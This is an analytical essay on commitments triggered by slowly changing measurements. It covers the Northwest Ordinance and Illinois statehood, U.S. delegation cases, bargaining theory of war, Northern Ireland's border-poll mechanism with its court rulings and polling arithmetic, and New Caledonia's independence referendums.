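# Binding commitments triggered by slowly changing measurements

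## What these commitments are and why parties make them

A conditional commitment is a promise to act later if a stated condition is met. Governments, companies and parties to peace agreements make many such promises. In some, the condition depends on a measurable quantity that changes slowly, such as the population of a territory, the share of a town's residents who speak a minority language, the share of voters who favour a change of sovereignty, or the score of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a test of dangerous abilities. The parties know what they have promised but not when the promise will fall due, or whether it ever will.

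The *Ordinance of 1787*, usually called the Northwest Ordinance, is an early and simple example. It set out how the United States would govern the land north-west of the Ohio River before that land had any states. At first a governor and three judges ran the territory. The Confederation Congress promised the settlers an elected assembly when their population reached one level, and admission to the Union as a state when it reached a higher one.

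### The parts of a trigger

Each promise in the Ordinance has an indicator (the quantity measured), a threshold (the value at which the commitment falls due), a decider (whoever has authority to rule that the condition holds), and a consequence (the action that must then follow). The trigger is the whole rule that joins these parts.

| Part | Assembly (section 9) | Statehood (Article V) |
|---|---|---|
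| Indicator | Free male inhabitants of full age | Free inhabitants |
| Threshold | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Decider | The governor, on proof from the inhabitants | None named |
| Consequence | Authority to elect an assembly | Admission on an equal footing with the original states |
| Protection against change | None stated | Alterable only "by common consent" |

It mattered politically who decided whether a threshold had been met. Arthur St. Clair, the governor from 1787 to 1802, was a Federalist, and according to *Northwest Ordinance of 1787*, the Federalists favoured slow progress towards statehood while the Republicans wanted it to be quick. The settlers therefore had to bring their proof of 5,000 men to an official whose party preferred to wait. The drafters named nobody to count the 60,000 inhabitants needed for statehood or to certify the result, so in practice Congress decided.

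Article V of the Ordinance required Congress to admit a state with 60,000 free inhabitants (it "shall be admitted"), provided that its constitution was republican and conformed to the Ordinance. Congress could admit a smaller state early if this was consistent with the general interest, but it did not have to.

Illinois used that opening to become a state. The census of 1810 had found 12,282 people there, according to PR51st, a group that campaigns for Puerto Rican statehood. When the territory petitioned for admission in 1817, its delegate in Congress, Nathaniel Pope, and his nephew Daniel Pope Cook first tried to bypass the population requirement. Congress refused, as Illinois Issues recounts in *Illinois' Birth*. Pope then took up Cook's argument that Illinois was certain to reach 60,000 eventually, so Congress might as well accept two-thirds of that number now. Congress agreed to 40,000,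 a concession it had already made to Ohio, according to *Statehood (1815–1833)*, a history from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. Cook's argument has some force against any threshold based on a gradual indicator, because if everyone expects the indicator to cross the threshold, insisting on the exact figure only causes delay.

Pope also persuaded Congress to have territorial officials take the census (Lousin, 2018), although some congressmen doubted that the territory had even 40,000 people. The officials began on 1 April 1818, before the U.S. Congress's *Act to enable the people of the Illinois territory to form* a state government became law on 18 April. They wanted statehood, and they counted 40,258 people. That was probably too high. Illinois Issues reports that they counted some settlers several times and included migrants who were only passing through, and SIUE puts the true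 population at about 36,000. The archivist Margaret Cross Norton rechecked the surviving schedules and found that most of the census commissioners had also added up their columns wrongly, though her totals differ only slightly from the published ones.

Congress still admitted Illinois, by a resolution of 3 December 1818 that Law Dictionary reprints under *Illinois*. Article V allowed the lower threshold. The weak point was the count. People with a stake in the result carried it out, and it was about 12 per cent too high if the later estimate is right.

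### Gradual conditions, emergencies and fixed dates

Legislators have other ways to promise action in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court discussed several in *Field v. Clark*, an 1892 tariff case. One was an emergency trigger in an act of 1794, which let the President close American ports to shipping while Congress was not in session, "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". Such a condition may arise overnight, its approach can't be measured on a scale, and the only test is the decider's opinion. Another law used fixed dates. Congress promised to pay a bounty of two cents a pound on high-grade domestic sugar from 1 July 1891 until 1 July 1905. Nobody could dispute when the bounty began or ended, but it would run for fourteen years whether or not the growers still needed it.

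With a gradual condition, observers can follow successive readings toward the threshold, estimate when the indicator will reach it and prepare. They can also spend the intervening years trying to influence the indicator, the threshold or the choice of who does the counting, as Pope did. An emergency leaves little time for this, and with a calendar date they can only try to change the law itself.

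### Agreement without a shared forecast

Parties who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do in each case. Suppose one side thinks an indicator has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the threshold within twenty years, and the other thinks the chance is 20 per cent. If the threshold is reached, the promised consequence would be a gain of 10 units for the hopeful side and a loss of 10 for the doubtful side. By their own estimates, the hopeful side gains a promise worth 8 and the doubtful side gives up only 2. Both will be content to sign if the hopeful side offers a concession today worth between 2 and 8. A fixed date would force them to argue about the forecast, whereas a conditional promise lets each side keep its own. But the disagreement remains, and when the readings make plain which side's forecast was wrong, that side will have a reason to contest the count or the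 rule.

This form of commitment also lets the parties avoid paying for a precaution they may never need. If the precaution costs C and the danger it guards against has probability p of arising, a promise to act only when the danger appears has an expected cost of p × C, paid later. AI developers have used this reasoning in promising stronger safeguards only for models that reach a stated level of dangerous ability. The parties benefit from waiting only if somebody notices that the threshold has been crossed in time to act.

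Courts have accepted a version of this reasoning for legislation. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reasoned that useful laws often depend on things "which cannot be known to the law-making power" when it legislates, and that forbidding such laws would stop government from working. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted this passage with approval in *Field v. Clark*.

### The commitment problem

Different forecasts cannot be the whole explanation, because parties also want conditional commitments when they agree completely about what is coming. Suppose both sides know that the weaker one will grow stronger. The weaker side would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the stronger side would like to believe that promise. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why such a promise can fail between states that might go to war, even though both would gain from it.

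1. Two sides, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period. If they fight, A wins with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability p₂ from tomorrow onwards. The winner has its way for good, and fighting costs B an amount c.
2. From tomorrow A will use its new strength. It will demand the share x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ), which leaves B just willing to accept rather than fight. Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to the present one.
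3. B foresees this. The most that A can offer today is everything, so peace is worth at most 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ) to B over all periods.
4. Fighting today is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c to B. That is the larger sum whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², and B then attacks.

Suppose δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and fighting costs each side 1. B gets 6 from fighting now and at most 2.8 from peace, so it fights, and A is left with 2. If something could hold A to a permanent share of 0.35, B would get 6.5 and A 3.5, and both would be better off than in a war. But once A has grown strong, it could get 6 by fighting, so B cannot rely on A's promise alone. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack by A. He gives the example of 1914, when Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the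 Balkans to avert an Austrian and German attack. He thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and bureaucratic politics. He showed that bargaining breaks down when the change in power from one period to the next exceeds what the sides save by not fighting. In his simplest case, with patient parties and fighting that destroys a share d of what they are dividing, war follows if A's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d) in one period. If fighting destroys a fifth, the limit is 0.25. A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 exceeds that limit if it happens in one period, but not if it is spread over four periods in steps of 0.1.

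This mostly helps commitments that rest on slow indicators, since a slow change gives the parties time to bargain as it happens. But Powell also considers power that jumps at a particular point, such as when ceded territory includes a mountain pass, and a large enough jump leads to breakdown again. A trigger can create such a jump by law. A territory's population may grow by a few hundred people a month, but its political position changes all at once on the day it becomes a state. The larger the consequence, the stronger the losing side's incentive to act just before the threshold.

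A conditional commitment settles future terms in advance. The rising side learns what it will receive at the threshold, so it has less reason to fight for it early, and the declining side learns what it will keep. But writing the terms down does not enforce them. Fearon's result holds where no third party can guarantee the agreement, and a written trigger without a court, an outside guarantor or some other penalty for breach leaves the parties with the same problem they had before. Powell notes that the difficulty also arises inside states, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The drafters of the Northwest Ordinance tried to avoid this by placing the statehood promise among "articles of compact" between the original states and the people of the territory, which neither could alter alone. The promise of an assembly was not in those articles and lacked this protection.

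The commitment problem explains why a binding conditional promise would be valuable to both parties, but it predicts less well who will break one. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will keep the peace, since they gain by waiting. Yet Germany and Japan, which Monteiro and Debs describe as both weak and rising at the time, went to war in the Second World War. A side that expects to grow may still be unwilling to wait for a threshold.

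### Letting an official find the fact

If a statute's trigger depends on an official announcing that a condition holds, the official may seem to have made the law. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this legal objection in *Field v. Clark*. In the Tariff Act of 1890, Congress let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides duty-free, but required the President to suspend that privilege for any producing country whose duties on American goods he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The challengers argued that this gave him legislative power.

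The majority disagreed, reasoning that Congress itself had decided that the suspension should occur and had set the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee and ten on tea. The Court called the President "the mere agent of the law-making department" because he had to issue the proclamation once he found the fact, and could decide only how long the suspension lasted.

Justice Lamar and Chief Justice Fuller agreed with the outcome of the case but not with this part of the reasoning. They accepted earlier laws, of 1809 and 1810, that made trade with Britain or France depend on whether either country had revoked its edicts against neutral shipping, because Congress had defined the event and the President only had to ascertain it. But they thought the reasonableness of a foreign tariff was a question of policy. An older treatise, which Chest of Books reproduces under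 the heading *Field V Clark*, gives a similar test. It says the doctrine is safe as long as the legislature can state the fact precisely and the official can ascertain it with certainty. A headcount of 60,000 easily meets that test, but finding that a majority would probably vote for something, or that a machine has become dangerous, takes much more judgement.

In 1928 the Court extended the principle to a quantity that keeps changing. In *J. W. Hampton v. United States*, it upheld a tariff law that let the President adjust duties as the gap between American and foreign production costs changed. In the Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Chief Justice Taft approved of letting the executive "find the changing difference from time to time". Congress had listed the criteria, limited the size of any change and required the Tariff Commission to investigate before the President acted. These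 cases establish that an American statute may depend on a measured fact, but a later Congress can still repeal the statute before anyone measures the fact.

### Triggers that lead to a vote

A trigger is a threshold rule when the consequence follows from the finding without a further vote. In *Field v. Clark*, the President's proclamation changed the duties directly. Article V of the Northwest Ordinance is a threshold rule as written, although Congress did vote on the resolution that admitted Illinois. Most commitments by AI developers are also threshold rules, since the safeguards are supposed to follow from the test result.

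A referendum-style trigger leads to a vote, which settles the matter. In the best-known case, the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, a British minister must call a referendum in Northern Ireland if there is evidence of probable majority support for Irish unity.

The difference matters most when the measurement is wrong. Under a threshold rule, the error can trigger the consequence directly. Illinois permanently became a state on a count that was probably several thousand people too high. A referendum gives the parties a second, better measurement of what they care about, so the first only has to be good enough to justify holding the vote. A mistaken reading then leads to a campaign and a lost vote, which can still be damaging in a divided society. Whoever decides whether to call the referendum also has more room to hesitate, because "probable support" is harder to pin down than a number of inhabitants,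 and a side that fears losing can concentrate on preventing the vote.

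## How Northern Ireland's consent mechanism works

The Government of Ireland Act 1920 partitioned Ireland and created Northern Ireland. Nationalists want Northern Ireland to join the Republic of Ireland, and unionists want it to remain in the United Kingdom. After decades of violence over this question, the British and Irish governments and eight parties or groupings in Northern Ireland reached the Good Friday Agreement, also called the Belfast Agreement, on 10 April 1998. The Democratic Unionist Party, which later became the largest unionist party, did not support it.

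The signatories agreed that Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom while a majority of its people wanted that, and would join a united Ireland if a majority came to want that instead. Unionists who expected their majority to last could accept these terms, as could nationalists who expected it to end.

The negotiators also agreed on draft clauses for a British statute and attached them to the Agreement, which voters in both parts of Ireland approved on 22 May 1998. Parliament then copied the clauses almost word for word into section 1 and Schedule 1 of the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*. In *Raymond McCord's Application* (2020), the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland explained that the Agreement's passages on a unity vote have legal force only through the Act.

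### From the minister's order to the transfer of sovereignty

Under Schedule 1, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a British government minister, is responsible for calling a vote on Irish unity, usually known as a border poll. Paragraph 1 lets the minister order a poll without meeting any test. Paragraph 2 requires the minister to order one once it "appears likely to him" that most of the people voting would choose a united Ireland.

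| Part | Power to call a poll (paragraph 1) | Duty to call a poll (paragraph 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | None named; the minister judges the public interest | How people would vote |
| Threshold | None | A majority for unity "appears likely" |
| Decider | Secretary of State | Secretary of State |
| Consequence | The minister may order a poll | The minister must order a poll |
| Limit | No poll within seven years of the last one | The same |

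Schedule 1 lets the minister choose the date, the question and who can vote, all of which the order must specify. Section 96 of the Act requires each House of Parliament to approve a draft of the order. The Court of Appeal welcomed this as democratic oversight of an essentially political decision. But the duty in paragraph 2 falls only on the minister, and nothing in Schedule 1 obliges either House to approve the order he must propose.

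The seven-year gap between polls is shorter than the ten years in a 1973 statute. According to the Court of Appeal, it blocks the duty to call a poll as well as the power to call one, so Northern Ireland could have a clear majority for unity and no lawful way to vote on it for several years. This makes a premature poll risky for nationalists. Bill White, director of the pollster LucidTalk, told The Irish Times that if the pro-unity side won 40 to 50 per cent in a first referendum it could try again after seven years, but that less than 40 per cent would be "disastrous" for it. By the newspaper's figures, outright support for unity rose by 1.14 percentage points a year over the past decade. If that pace held, seven years would add about eight points, enough to turn a defeat at 43 per cent into a narrow win.

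A simple majority of those voting decides the poll. The Working Group on Unification Referendums on the Island of Ireland, made up of twelve academics, took no view on whether unity was desirable. Its *Final Report* (Constitution Unit, 2021) concluded that requiring more than 50 per cent plus one would breach the Agreement.

Neither section 1 nor Schedule 1 sets a minimum turnout, so a poll would count even if one side boycotted it, as nationalists did in 1973. The British government held that border poll to try to calm the violence, and nationalists stayed away because they knew they would lose. On a turnout of 58 per cent, 591,820 people (99 per cent) voted to stay in the United Kingdom and 6,463 voted against. According to the Irish Times, ballots were burnt, polling stations were raided and a British soldier was killed. The Working Group judged that the vote neither took the border out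 of politics nor brought greater stability. A referendum can correct a mistaken reading of public opinion only if both sides take part. Under the present rules a unionist boycott could not stop unity, but it would leave the new state with a large population that had never accepted the vote.

The Agreement requires the Republic's consent to unity as well as Northern Ireland's, "freely and concurrently given, North and South", but does not specify how the Republic is to give it. The Constitution Unit's Working Group concluded that the Republic would need its own referendum, mainly because it would have to amend or replace its constitution, and that Irish constitutional law would oblige the Irish government to hold one if the North had voted for unity. The two votes could take place on the same day, or the North could vote first if the terms on which the South would vote were already known.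 Sir Paul Girvan, the High Court judge who first heard McCord's case, thought that the two governments would in practice have to agree on parallel polls.

If a majority in the North chooses unity, section 1 requires the Secretary of State to lay before Parliament whatever proposals the two governments have agreed for giving effect to it. The section sets no deadline and doesn't cover a failure to agree. In the Working Group's reading, the governments could take time over final preparations but could not delay for unrelated reasons or make unity depend on a further vote about its details. The Irish and British parliaments would both have to legislate. If only the Irish parliament did, Northern Ireland would become disputed territory, part of Ireland under Irish law and of the United Kingdom under British law.

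### What the courts decided

The phrase "appears likely" leaves much to the Secretary of State's judgment. In June 2017 Raymond McCord, who campaigns for victims of the conflict, asked the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland to make the Secretary of State publish a policy on when he would call a border poll. The Irish Times reported in *Victims campaigner loses legal challenge over border poll* that McCord's lawyers claimed the existing criteria were too vague. The judge, Girvan, dismissed the case in *In the matter of an application by Raymond McCord* (2018), and three appeal judges upheld his decision in April 2020.

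McCord argued that such a serious power should be used consistently and openly, especially in a society emerging from conflict, and that only a published policy could ensure this. He also said ministers could prepare the policy calmly, well before anyone needed it. The Court of Appeal replied that consistency was the wrong standard. A planning authority or benefits office decides many similar cases and should treat them alike, but a border poll would come up rarely and in new circumstances each time, and circumstances could change quickly, as they just had with Brexit. The judges said a policy with firm criteria would take away the flexibility that the parties had agreed to give the minister, while a policy loose enough to preserve it would be "worthless" because it would only repeat the wording of the Act. They added that consulting on a policy could itself disrupt power-sharing between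 unionists and nationalists.

The court distinguished the minister's power to call a poll from his duty to call one. When considering whether to use the power, he asks whether a poll would be in the public interest, and he may weigh the danger of unrest or the state of the devolved government. The duty depends only on how people would probably vote, and the court held that it arises even if a poll would not be in the public interest. A minister who believed that a referendum would wreck power-sharing could refuse to call one under paragraph 1, but he could not lawfully refuse for that reason once he thought a majority for unity likely.

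In both cases he must act honestly and with "rigorous impartiality", a phrase from the treaty between the two governments. As one example of a breach, the court described a minister calling a poll while support for the Union was falling, solely to win it and so delay unity by seven years. This is slightly at odds with Girvan's view, which the appeal judges summarised without objection, that a minister might lawfully hold a poll he expected the Union to win in order to settle the issue for a time. The same order could serve either purpose, and a court would have to infer which one the minister intended.

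McCord also tried to challenge the minister's failure to call a poll. The government replied that there was nothing to review, because the Secretary of State had never formally decided against a poll and had only seen no reason to hold one. Girvan was not persuaded that a reviewable decision existed and refused to let this challenge proceed, and McCord did not appeal that refusal. A minister who keeps quiet is therefore harder to take to court than one who announces a refusal and gives reasons. The ruling dealt with the power in paragraph 1, at a time when few people thought the threshold was near. Strong evidence of a majority for unity would make it much harder to claim that the minister had decided nothing.

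A minister who acted dishonestly, irrationally or for party advantage would still be acting unlawfully. *Beguiling Constitutional Narratives 2* (The Pensive Quill, 2025) therefore goes too far in concluding that the courts left the minister with no meaningful limits. Some other critics also think the courts gave up too much, and it is fair to say that McCord's case supplied no standard by which an outsider could show that an honest minister had misread the evidence.

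The case also exposed a circularity in the indicator. The duty in paragraph 2 depends on what a majority "of those voting" would want, but the minister decides who may vote. McCord's lawyers argued that the minister had to choose the electorate before he could predict its verdict. They listed groups whose inclusion was debatable, including 16-year-olds, people born in Northern Ireland who live elsewhere, and long-term residents from other countries. The judges accepted that the two questions were connected. But according to the summary in the Judicial Communications Office's *Court dismisses appeal by Raymond McCord on border poll* (2020), the minister may assess opinion among the voters he would expect to include and need not announce who they are until he orders a poll. If opinion were close to even, he could therefore trigger or avoid the duty by changing which voters he assumed would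 be included.

### The evidence a minister can use

The Act is silent on evidence, and the courts went little further than mentioning polls and election results. The Constitution Unit's Working Group tried to be more specific. It named six kinds of evidence that a Secretary of State might consult:

- votes cast in elections
- surveys and opinion polls
- qualitative evidence
- a vote in the Northern Ireland Assembly
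- the seats that parties win at elections
- demographic data

The group said the minister must take all relevant evidence into account, but with two exceptions it declined to say how much weight each type should carry. Qualitative sources should not justify a conclusion that contradicts strong quantitative evidence, and demographic data can provide only context.

That last restriction may surprise readers, because Catholics have mostly been nationalists and Protestants mostly unionists, and the census counts both far more precisely than any poll can. According to The Irish Times, Catholics had become the largest religious group by the 2021 census, while the share of people who gave their current religion as Protestant had fallen dramatically. If religion were a good guide to voting, support for unity would be close to a majority, but the newspaper's polling average puts it at 35 per cent.

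Much of the difference comes from people who identify with neither side. This group appears to account for most of the fall in the Protestant share. Its members have little religion and mixed politics, and many are too young to remember the violence. The census counts them but doesn't record how they would vote. Some Catholics must also prefer the Union or be undecided, or support for unity would be higher than it is. Northern Ireland's census is accurate, but it measures religious background rather than support for unity, unlike the Illinois count of 1818, which measured the right quantity badly.

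Party votes measure support for a united Ireland more directly, but they mislead too. The Irish Times found that the gap between unionist and nationalist parties in Assembly elections had narrowed to one percentage point, while its polling average still had the Union 13 points ahead. Counting only the votes or seats of nationalist parties also leaves out people who favour unity but vote for parties that take no side on the border. In a LucidTalk poll of November 2026, reported by the pro-unity site Republican News in *Irish unity momentum sets scene for referendum* (2026), 80 per cent of Alliance and Green supporters aspired to a united Ireland, at least eventually. The Court of Appeal similarly held that the minister's judgement could not rest "purely on perceived religion" or be "driven solely by opinion poll evidence".

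The Working Group said a consistent body of evidence would have to build up before the duty arose, and that an independent panel of experts might help the minister to assess it. It also warned that long reflection could reduce public confidence in the process. If opinion stayed finely balanced for long, the minister might do better to use the power in paragraph 1 to call a vote without waiting for the duty to arise.

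### What the polls imply

Pollsters ask people directly how they would vote on Irish unity. The Irish Times' *Irish unity tracker* averages three years of these polls, counting only those of about 1,000 people by experienced pollsters. In October 2026 the average was 48 per cent for staying in the United Kingdom, 35 per cent for a united Ireland and 17 per cent undecided.

How far this is from a majority depends on what the undecided do. If everybody votes, unity needs 15 of the 17 undecided points, or about 88 per cent of them, to reach 50 per cent. If the undecided stay at home, or a pollster leaves them out, unity has 35/(35 + 48), or 42 per cent. Unity trails by 13 points among decided respondents. If they all vote but fewer than 13 of the 17 undecided points turn out, unity loses even if every undecided respondent who votes chooses it.

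Undecided voters probably lean towards staying in the United Kingdom. Katy Hayward, a political sociologist and member of the Working Group, told The Irish Times that many of them, when pressed, move towards what they already know. Suppose that 17 per cent are still undecided and that they split two to one for the Union. Unity would gain about 5.7 points from them, so it would need just over 44.3 per cent outright support to win. With the undecided excluded, the same survey would show 53.4 per cent for unity. A poll showing 52 per cent for unity "excluding don't knows" could therefore describe an electorate that would vote to stay.

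The most recent single poll shows a much closer result than the average. Republican News reports that LucidTalk's online poll for the pro-Union Belfast Telegraph found 42 per cent for unity, 46 per cent for the Union and 12 per cent undecided. Excluding the undecided, support for unity is 47.7 per cent; including them, unity needs two-thirds of them to reach 50 per cent. A three-year average lags behind a rising trend by about eighteen months, but at 1.14 points a year that lag accounts for less than two of the seven points between the two estimates of support for unity. The rest must come from differences between pollsters, chance, or a recent acceleration that one poll cannot establish.

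Campaigners can quote two larger figures from the same survey. About 55 per cent wanted a united Ireland now or at some time in the future, and more than two in three thought a referendum should take place. Neither figure meets the test in paragraph 2, which concerns how people would vote in the poll the minister is considering. People can want a referendum so that they can vote against unity.

Suppose that support for unity has grown, and a poll of 1,000 people who have made up their minds puts it at 51 per cent. Calculating the chance that a true majority exists takes three steps.

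1. The standard error, which measures how far a random sample typically strays from the truth, is √(0.51 × 0.49 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points.
2. The reading is 1 point above 50 per cent, which is 1/1.58 = 0.63 standard errors.
3. If every true value was about equally plausible before the poll, the chance that the true share exceeds 50 per cent is the area under a normal curve up to 0.63 standard errors above its centre. That is about 74 per cent.

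This includes only random sampling error. Polls also go wrong because some kinds of people don't respond, the weighting is off, or respondents answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one. These errors can shift every poll in the same direction. The table shows the effect if they are typically 2 points, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Evidence, with unity at 51 per cent | Standard error | Chance of a true majority |
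|---|---|---|
| One poll, sampling error only | 1.6 points | 74% |
| Five polls averaged, sampling error only | 0.7 points | 92% |
| One poll, with a further shared error of 2 points | 2.5 points | 65% |
| Five polls averaged, with the same shared error | 2.1 points | 68% |

Averaging several polls greatly reduces sampling error but barely reduces an error they all share. This is a reason for the minister to consider different kinds of evidence, as the Working Group advised, and not only more polls.

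Whether 65 or 74 per cent is enough depends on what "likely" means. In ordinary English it means more probable than not, and any figure in the table would pass. The Constitution Unit's Working Group leaned towards this reading, saying that the minister should call a referendum if a vote for unity appears likely, "even if by a slender margin". White said it could be argued that polls would have to show "significantly more than 50 per cent". A minister who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of a majority would need to see 52.6 per cent in a single poll if only sampling error mattered, and about 54.2 per cent with the shared error included. At the pace of the past decade, support for unity would take between three and four years to rise from 50 to 54 per cent.

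No calculation of this kind can account for how the campaign would change people's views. White pointed to Scotland, where by his account support for independence rose from 25 per cent to 45 per cent in the vote. He compared present polling on unity to a long-range weather forecast, since nobody yet knows what a united Ireland would look like. The test in paragraph 2 is how people would vote, presumably after hearing the arguments, but polls can only measure what they think beforehand.

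### The dispute over published criteria

A minister could reasonably say, based on the averages in late 2026, that the threshold was not close. People mostly argued that year about whether he should explain how he would know when it was.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and appointed Chris Bryant as Secretary of State for Northern Ireland. By the end of the month, Bryant had said that he was not starting a border poll that year (The Irish Times, *New Northern Secretary ‘deliberately’ avoids answering united Ireland question*, 2026). Burnham went further on 27 August, during his first visit to Belfast as prime minister, saying that a border poll was "off the table" and that referendums "can really take you backwards" (The Irish Times, *Border poll on united Ireland ‘off the table’, says Burnham*, 2026). Nationalists accused him of trying to remove a right that the Agreement guarantees,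 while unionists welcomed the remark.

Bryant then said Burnham had meant only that a poll was not up for discussion "now", during that visit, and that both men remained committed to every part of the Agreement. *‘Off the Table’* (Nyatanga, 2026) explains why this correction mattered legally. A government may decline to use the power in paragraph 1 because it has other priorities, such as public services and the cost of living. But it cannot rule out a poll without regard to the evidence, because the duty in paragraph 2 would override those priorities. The assessment also belongs by statute to the Secretary of State, not the prime minister, though in practice Downing Street would certainly be involved. Bryant's own July statement was likewise safe only as a forecast, because paragraph 2 applies "at any time" and he could not have kept to the statement if the evidence had changed in the autumn.

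On 7 September Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (the Irish prime minister), responded that the negotiators of 1998 had left the criteria for a border poll "perhaps deliberately vague" and that the issue "has to be discussed", as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Taoiseach says criteria for Northern Ireland border poll need to be discussed* (2026). Martin had been a member of the Irish government that signed the Agreement. He defended Burnham, who he thought had said nothing that earlier prime ministers had not, and considered it more important to reduce the differences that had grown between North and South in areas such as health and education. Three days later he objected to leaving the decision with a British minister and said that Dublin and London should move "in lockstep", according to The Irish Times' *‘Unsatisfactory’ that British minister responsible for calling Irish unity poll, says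 Martin* (2026).

The two leaders met in Manchester later that month. According to The Irish Post's *Prime Minister and Taoiseach strengthen ties in Manchester*, Martin said afterwards that they had not discussed unity in detail and that he did not think the British government was "at that position". McNally (2026), in *Britain not ready to set out border poll criteria, says Taoiseach*, took this as a refusal, for now, to publish criteria.

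Bryant came under renewed pressure in November. He said that it was for the people of Northern Ireland to decide their future and added, as The Irish Times reported, "I don't detect a move for everybody wanting to join a united island." He was presumably speaking loosely. The Act requires a probable majority of voters, so waiting for "everybody" would be the wrong test. When reporters asked on 19 November what criteria he would use, he repeated the statutory phrase, saying that he would call a poll when a majority for unity appeared likely (EFE, *Dublín insta a Londres a negociar los criterios para un referéndum*, Infobae, 2026).

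Simon Harris, the Irish deputy prime minister, answered the next day. He accepted that the decision was Bryant's and asked only that the two governments reach a common understanding of which criteria the minister might consider. He said the Irish government could propose some before the end of the year.

Harris's request is more modest than McCord's. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the minister need not publish a policy, and it warned against one that would bind him permanently, but it did not prevent him from describing how he reads the evidence. He could say whether he leaves out undecided respondents, how he treats polls that use different methods, what probability he takes "likely" to mean, and whether he would consult independent experts. None of this depends on Brexit or the state of the economy, and he would still be free to judge how events might affect the vote. Nationalists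 could then check, to some extent, whether he had applied the test, which they now have to take on trust.

The case for leaving the threshold vague is mainly political. If a minister named a figure, every poll near it would set off a campaign for or against a referendum, and unionists would know when their last chance to resist was approaching. An uncertain threshold spreads that pressure over several years. It also spared the negotiators of 1998 an argument about numbers that might have prevented the Agreement. But the advantage of vagueness is likely to shrink as support for unity grows. Little is lost by leaving the criteria unstated while the Union is well ahead, because almost any reasonable criteria would lead to the same conclusion. If the two sides were level, the conclusion would depend on details such as how to treat the undecided, and a minister who chose a method then would seem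 to be choosing the result.

For now the Irish parties have turned to preparing. Harris's party, Fine Gael, has proposed a forum to study the consequences of unity over five years, and Martin has proposed a "Future Studies" initiative. In *Simon Harris on Northern Ireland* (2026), an interview The Irish Times published on 30 November, Harris argued that any Irish government had a duty to plan, whether or not a majority supported unity. He asked Burnham's critics to imagine that the prime minister had instead promised a referendum within a year. "What would we have said then?" he asked. "There's no work done."

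## Other settlements that end in a vote

In Northern Ireland, a border poll becomes compulsory only when a minister thinks a majority for unity is likely. Two settlements in the South Pacific instead set a deadline for a vote, regardless of apparent public opinion. France and the rival parties of New Caledonia signed one on 5 May 1998, less than four weeks after the Good Friday Agreement. Papua New Guinea and the leaders of Bougainville, an island region in the country's east, signed the other on 30 August 2001. The votes took place by the deadlines, but neither territory is independent and both disputes continue.

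### New Caledonia

France took possession of New Caledonia in 1853. Most supporters of independence are Kanaks, the indigenous people, and their main coalition is the FLNKS. Their opponents, who want to stay French, call themselves loyalists. After violence between the two camps in the 1980s, the Matignon Accords of 1988 scheduled a vote on self-determination for 1998.

That vote never happened. Gosselin (2026) recounts in *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à la Nouvelle-Calédonie*, a report for the French National Assembly, that the parties preferred to negotiate as the date approached. The leader of the main loyalist party feared that a referendum in 1998 would divide New Caledonians again and set them back ten years. The two camps and the French government signed the Nouméa Accord instead. It put the vote off for twenty years and meanwhile moved powers from Paris to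 New Caledonia in stages. Voters approved it in November 1998, with 71 per cent in favour, and France gave it constitutional force.

Section 5 of the Accord, which the United Nations published in English, set out the procedure:

1. The Congress, New Caledonia's legislature, could choose a date during its fourth five-year term, by a three-fifths majority.
2. If it had not done so by the end of the fourth year, the French state had to hold the vote in the fifth.
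3. If voters refused independence, a third of the members of Congress could call another vote, in the second year after the first. After another refusal they could call one more.
4. After three refusals, the "political partners" would meet to consider the situation.

A divided legislature would struggle to reach a three-fifths majority, but the French state had to hold the first vote even if the legislature deadlocked. Only a third of the legislature was needed to demand the repeat votes, so the independence parties could do so without loyalist help. A vote for independence would have meant full sovereignty for the whole territory, and no province could opt out. If voters refused, New Caledonia kept every power it had already gained, so a defeat used up one of the independence side's three chances but took away no existing autonomy.

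The negotiators also settled who could vote, because newcomers from France might otherwise have outvoted the Kanaks. The main groups they admitted were people who had qualified for the 1998 ballot, which required ten years' residence; people with Kanak customary status or born in New Caledonia, if their main ties were there; and people who could prove in 2013 that they had lived there continuously for twenty years. The parties wrote these rules two decades before the first vote, so nobody could adjust them to suit the latest polls. A Secretary of State for Northern Ireland has more freedom, because the office holder chooses the electorate when ordering a border poll.

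On 4 November 2018, New Caledonia voted against independence by 56.7 per cent to 43.3 per cent (Turpin, 2019, *La consultation relative à l'autodétermination et les élections provinciales en Nouvelle-Calédonie*). Support rose to 47 per cent in the repeat vote of 2020. Another increase of the same size would have brought it to just under 51 per cent, though two results are a weak basis for a forecast.

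The third vote, in 2021, did not test that forecast. Covid had killed many people in the territory, and the independence movement asked for a later date so that Kanak communities could mourn. Mediapart's *New Caledonia political opponents agree state within state deal* reports that the authorities refused and the movement boycotted the vote. The loyalists won, and since Section 5 required no minimum turnout, the boycotted vote still counted as the independence movement's last chance.

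Tension over reforming a different electoral roll, the one for the provincial assemblies and the Congress, set off the riots of May 2024. Tahiti Infos' *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) explains that since 1998 only people who had settled by then, and their descendants, could vote in those elections. Loyalists wanted the French government to open the roll, but independence supporters saw this as diluting the Kanak vote. People died in the riots, and Maclellan reports that one in six private-sector workers lost their jobs. The provincial roll also mattered for independence because it determined who elected the Congress, and a third of the Congress could call the repeat referendums.

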